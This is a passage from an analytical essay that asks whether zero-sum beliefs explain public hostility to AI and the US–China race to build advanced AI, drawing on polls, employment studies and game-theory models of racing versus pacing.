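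The longer history also fits poorly with Smith's explanation. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman points out that Americans viewed the internet very favourably in 1999, and that 71% of them thought in 2015 that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2015, most of the disappointing decades that Smith describes had already passed. If those decades had taught Americans to fear any new technology, it is hard to see why most of them still thought well of the companies producing it.

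The effects economists have measured are probably also too small. In the international data, people who grew up with economic growth five percentage points a year slower scored about 0.02 higher on a zero-sum scale from 0 to 1. Suppose zero-sum belief affects views of AI as strongly as it is associated with views of immigration, which differ by about 0.17 between the lowest and highest scores on the zero-sum index. Slow growth would then shift views of AI by about 0.02 × 0.17, or 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different measures of zero-sum belief, but the true effect could be ten times larger and still be small.

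### Whether the fear is mistaken

Even if zero-sum belief makes people hostile to AI, their hostility reflects a bias only if they are wrong about who gains and who loses. Most of the evidence so far concerns jobs, and it is mixed.

Three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reported in August 2026 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", does not describe a general collapse in employment. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in total headcount. The news site Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring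 in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

A 23-year-old looking for her first programming job therefore has some reason to worry that AI will make one harder to find, though the studies differ on how much of the decline AI has caused. Like the man the workshop owner's machine replaced, she can lose out even if the economy grows.

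Many more people hold the stronger belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park found that 71% of Americans expect this over the next 20 years, while 5% expect AI to create more jobs. Studies of the first four years after ChatGPT cannot show whether a 20-year forecast is right. People can also expect fewer jobs without believing that one person's gain is another's loss, since AI could reduce employment while making the country much richer.

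Zero-sum belief is a poor explanation for the fear that AI could kill everyone, because nobody would gain at anybody's expense if that happened. Roser cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so this fear may account for a good part of the hostility to AI.

### Other explanations

Krugman gives five reasons for the hostility, none of which requires people to be biased.

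One other explanation for hostility to AI is that AI companies have warned of terrible consequences. In 2025, the head of Anthropic said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20%. Krugman thinks that companies made such predictions partly to attract investors and frighten businesses into adopting AI. Whatever the companies' motives, people who believe these warnings can fear AI without having a zero-sum outlook.

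Krugman also argues that companies force AI on people. Employers require their workers to use it, and Google has put it into its search engine with no way to opt out. This matters for the zero-sum account because the standard argument that both sides gain from a trade assumes that either can refuse. When a worker has to use a tool she dislikes, her employer may gain while she loses.

Krugman also blames distrust of technology companies for the hostility to AI. The goodwill the companies had in 2015 was gone by 2022, which he attributes to the harm done by social media and the declining quality of their products. This explanation fits the timing better than Smith's does, because Americans already distrusted the industry when ChatGPT arrived and so had reason to be suspicious of what the companies would do next.

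Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, give people a more local reason to object. Krugman cites a poll in which 57% of Americans would oppose one in their neighbourhood and 14% would support it. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. Some objections, such as those about water use, are weak. Smith cites an estimate that all American data centres, including those not used for AI, used only about 0.2% of the country's freshwater in 2023. But he accepts that their demand for electricity can strain local grids. A resident who pays more for electricity so that people elsewhere can use a chatbot really is worse off, unless someone compensates him.

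Krugman's last reason is that people associate AI with very rich men and expect it to make them richer. He develops this point in a second essay, *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (Krugman, 2026), which argues that hardly any of the benefits have reached ordinary Americans, despite enormous investment. About two-thirds of the cost of a large AI data centre goes on computing equipment, most of which the United States imports, so even the construction boom creates few jobs. This is good evidence for the "hardly any jobs" in the essay's subtitle, but the title's claim that AI "does nothing for them" is too strong, since half of the workers in EIG's survey used AI for personal tasks and presumably found it useful.

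### How defenders of the zero-sum account can reply

A defender of Smith can accept most of Krugman's reasons and argue that zero-sum belief determines how people respond to them. If two people hear a chief executive predict mass unemployment and an economist predict faster growth, the more zero-sum of the two may find the first prediction easier to believe. On this view, hostility rose when it did because of ChatGPT, and zero-sum belief helps to explain which people became hostile. Krugman's last reason may itself be an example of zero-sum belief, since many people think that the rich gain at everyone else's expense. The statement about income classes was the only one of the four in the zero-sum index for which "agree" was the most common answer.

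The defender can also object that comparing parties and age groups is too crude. Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum belief helps to explain disagreements within each party, and it might help to explain disagreements about AI in the same way. Republicans could have been more worried than Democrats in 2021 for reasons unrelated to zero-sum belief, while the people in each party with the strongest zero-sum beliefs were more worried than the rest.

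Both replies are reasonable, but they limit the account to explaining some of the differences between individuals. Zero-sum belief would not then explain why Americans as a whole dislike AI or why they came to dislike it so quickly. Researchers could test this narrower version by asking the same people about the four zero-sum statements, their view of AI, how much they trust technology companies and how secure their jobs are. If zero-sum belief still predicted hostility among people with similar levels of trust and job security, that would support Smith's second step, which currently lacks such evidence.

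## Whether zero-sum belief explains the AI race

Critics also use zero-sum thinking to explain the AI race, arguing that companies and governments hurry to develop more powerful systems because they wrongly see a contest that one side wins and the others lose. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, writes that leading AI companies and their investors gradually came to present AI development as a zero-sum game. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, object to the same framing in American policy towards China. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, warns that this framing makes conflict between the two countries more likely, perhaps over Taiwan.

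The prize in this contest is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.

### Whether there is a race at all

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

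If he is right, Americans who believe the story are mistaken about what China is trying to do. They need not also have a zero-sum bias, which would be a mistake about whether China's gain would be their loss. Someone who spreads the story for profit may not believe it at all. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives an example. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One of the officials came to see this as a sales pitch.

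The same article points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to roughly two to three. Chinese companies are clearly competing hard, but this does not show that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and his colleagues think it is not, at least judging by its public behaviour.

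*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) attacks the race framing on different grounds. It argues that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to stay ahead. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, and that AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns to prevent this. People who favour racing dispute that last prediction.

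### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give whoever has it complete military dominance. If so, coming second would be intolerable. According to Rendall and colleagues, he also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to make its systems safe, while a country in a close race could not. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

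None of this requires believing that AI is zero-sum. Aschenbrenner thinks everyone would suffer if a superintelligence escaped human control, and so wants time to prevent that. Amodei's 2024 plan would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming more democratic. Both men believe that whoever builds superintelligence first gains decisive power. They may be wrong, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would let the United States build such a system without attacking first. But a false belief about how powerful a technology will be is not a zero-sum bias.

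### Three games

Whether correcting zero-sum beliefs would end a race depends on what the rivals actually stand to gain and lose. Suppose two rivals each choose either to race or to pace, where pacing means developing AI slowly enough to keep it safe. The table gives invented payoffs for three situations.

| Game | Each side, if both pace | Each side, if both race | Lone racer | Lone pacer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
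| Zero-sum game | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In a zero-sum AI race, the payoffs always add up to zero, so no agreement can make both sides better off, and each side should race. But if racing even slightly raises the chance of an accident that harms both sides, the race is no longer zero-sum. Someone who thinks an AI race could kill everyone therefore can't consistently call it zero-sum.

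In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides do better if both pace than if both race. Yet each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival paces, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Correcting their beliefs does not end this race, because both sides can know that the situation is non-zero-sum and still race. Ending it requires changing the payoffs, for example with an enforceable penalty for racing.

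The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. In this game, the best choice depends on what the rival will do. If the rival paces with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pacing is at least as good as racing if *p* is 2/3 or more. A government that puts *p* at 60% will race even if its rival is willing to pace, so misjudging the rival can start a race that neither side wants.

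Zero-sum bias would do the most harm in a stag hunt, because it would lead a side to race when pacing might have been better. In a prisoner's dilemma, a biased side would race just as an unbiased one would, but it would not look for an agreement.

Babic and Wong say that AI is a stag hunt because rivals can use the same model at once and its owner can shut people out. But a game is a stag hunt only if pacing together beats racing alone, and we can't tell whether it does from the fact that two countries can share a model.

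Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, offer a better argument for the same conclusion. They start from two assumptions made by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states care most about survival. If so, a rival would have strong reason to attack a superintelligence project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. So both states should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and each should race only if it expects the other to.

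Their payoff table gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. It also gives 2 to a side that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which contradicts their text, so they presumably swapped the two figures. With those figures switched back, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. This would support their view that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. But in another of their examples, the United States sees an 80% chance that China will not build superintelligence and builds it anyway, because it thinks the risk of losing control is only 10%. The amount of trust needed therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the technology seems.

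Roussel and colleagues put this dependence into a formal model. Two states compete, and racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control. The model measures the harm from losing control against the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states, when the winner takes everything and the more capable side usually wins, their formulas give these results:

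- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races.

Both thresholds fall when the outcome of a race is less certain. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

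The exact numbers deserve little weight. The 15% comes from surveys in which experts disagreed widely, and two members of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. The model is still useful because its states have no zero-sum bias, yet they race because they think the danger is small compared with the prize. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, has reasoned the same way, saying that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than imperfect control of it.

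### When rivals care about being ahead

A state may also care about how much it gains compared with its rival, known as relative gains. Suppose it values its own payoff minus *k* times its rival's. If *k* is 0, it cares only about its own payoff. If *k* is 1 for both states, each cares only about the difference between their payoffs. One side's lead is the other's deficit, so every situation between them is zero-sum, and neither is mistaken to see it that way.

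Much weaker rivalry can be enough to start a race. In the stag hunt above, pacing together is now worth 4 − 4*k* to each side, while racing alone is still worth 3, because the rival gets nothing. When *k* is above 1/4, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With Katzke and Futerman's corrected payoffs, where pacing together is worth far more, *k* has to be above 0.8 for this to happen.

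Probably no government has a *k* of 1 where survival is at stake. Such a government would be indifferent between both countries flourishing and both being destroyed, since neither outcome puts it ahead of the other country.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains why states might care about relative gains. In his model, states want only their own welfare, but a rival that gains more today may use its advantage to attack tomorrow. This worry fades if an attacker would lose more than it gained from war. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) argues that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation most between two states and much less among many. The usual picture of the AI race, with two superpowers and a technology that might decide a war, is close to the worst case for cooperation.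 The dispute about decisive advantage matters so much because, if Arbel and Tokson are right that no lead lasts, China and the United States have much less reason to fear each other's progress.

### How well rivals judge each other

If the AI race is a stag hunt, much depends on whether each side judges the other correctly. Psychologists have found several reasons to doubt that they will. In *Social perception in negotiation* (1990), Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie had people negotiate over several issues, including some on which both sides wanted the same thing. Most people began with the fixed-pie bias, and those who overcame it early did better.

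*Second-order zero-sum misbeliefs*, which found that people overestimate how zero-sum others' beliefs are, is more directly relevant to the stag hunt. Suppose the true chance that a rival will pace is 75%, but a government overestimates how zero-sum the rival's beliefs are and so puts the chance at 60%. With the payoffs above, that error alone would make the government race, even if it didn't think in zero-sum terms itself.

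Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics, published in 2024, to test whether seeing things from the rival's side helps. They found signs in both countries of the "security dilemma", in which each side mistakes the other's defensive measures for aggression. Taking the rival's perspective helped less than scholars had supposed, and it could backfire when people saw the rival's aims as a threat.

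Some evidence also links zero-sum belief to armament, beyond the survey in which more zero-sum Americans favoured defence spending. In *A Warrior Society*, Różycka-Tran and colleagues compared 5,520 students in 30 countries. Across the 26 countries with data, the correlation between average scores on the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale and the military's share of government spending was only 0.37 and fell short of statistical significance. A broader index of militarisation, which also counts soldiers and heavy weapons, showed almost no link. Military spending predicted students' scores in a fuller model, but not once the researchers added civil liberties. They make no claim about cause, and their sample did not include China.

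None of this research measures what AI executives or government officials believe. They may be less prone to such errors than students and survey respondents, because they have expert advisers and strong reasons to judge their rivals accurately. Or they may be more prone, since people who have spent a career competing could come to expect competition everywhere.

### Zero-sum games in AI research

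Allan Dafoe and colleagues argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), and in a shorter *Nature* article the following year, that AI researchers had paid too much attention to zero-sum games such as chess and Go. Most real interactions are mixed-motive, meaning that interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Two drivers at a junction, for example, each want to go first, but neither wants a crash. Dafoe and colleagues therefore called for more work on AI that can communicate, make credible promises and find agreements.

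This claim is about which problems researchers chose, not about human bias. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear measure of success, and a program can improve at them by playing against itself. A researcher can choose them for these reasons while knowing that most of life isn't zero-sum. Programs trained mainly on such games may be poor at cooperating, whatever their makers believe.

The work could still matter for the race. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help states monitor arms-control agreements and make binding commitments. Better monitoring would help most in a stag hunt, where each side mainly needs to know what the other is doing, while binding commitments would be more useful in a prisoner's dilemma.

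### Which game the parties describe

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to slow AI development. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also called for laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

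People who thought AI was zero-sum would not make these proposals, since no agreement can benefit both companies in a zero-sum game. A law that binds everyone suits a prisoner's dilemma, because it removes the reward for racing alone. An agreement between companies fits a stag hunt better, as long as each can check that the others are keeping to it. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that companies could easily game this measure, in which case it would offer little reassurance.

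Proposals are weak evidence of what executives believe. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect established companies. Anthropic's delay also required little sacrifice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

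The American government talks much more as if there can be one winner. Its 2025 AI Action Plan describes "a race to achieve global dominance", and in September 2026 Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dominance is zero-sum by definition, because two countries cannot both dominate. Transformer quotes Sacks as saying that winning means having the world run on American technology rather than China's. Market share is also zero-sum, because even if the market grows enormously, one country's share can rise only if another's falls. A government with these goals has chosen to care about being ahead, which it can do without misunderstanding anything.

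The government also does not always act on this view. In December 2025, Trump allowed the American company Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. Both countries expected to gain from the deal.

Chinese officials describe AI in less competitive terms. China's main economic planning body has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which benefited many countries. Governments do not always say publicly what they intend, so this is only modest evidence that China would pace its AI development if the United States did.

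Each government's statements can still affect what the other expects. When the US government published the Action Plan, the China specialist Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.
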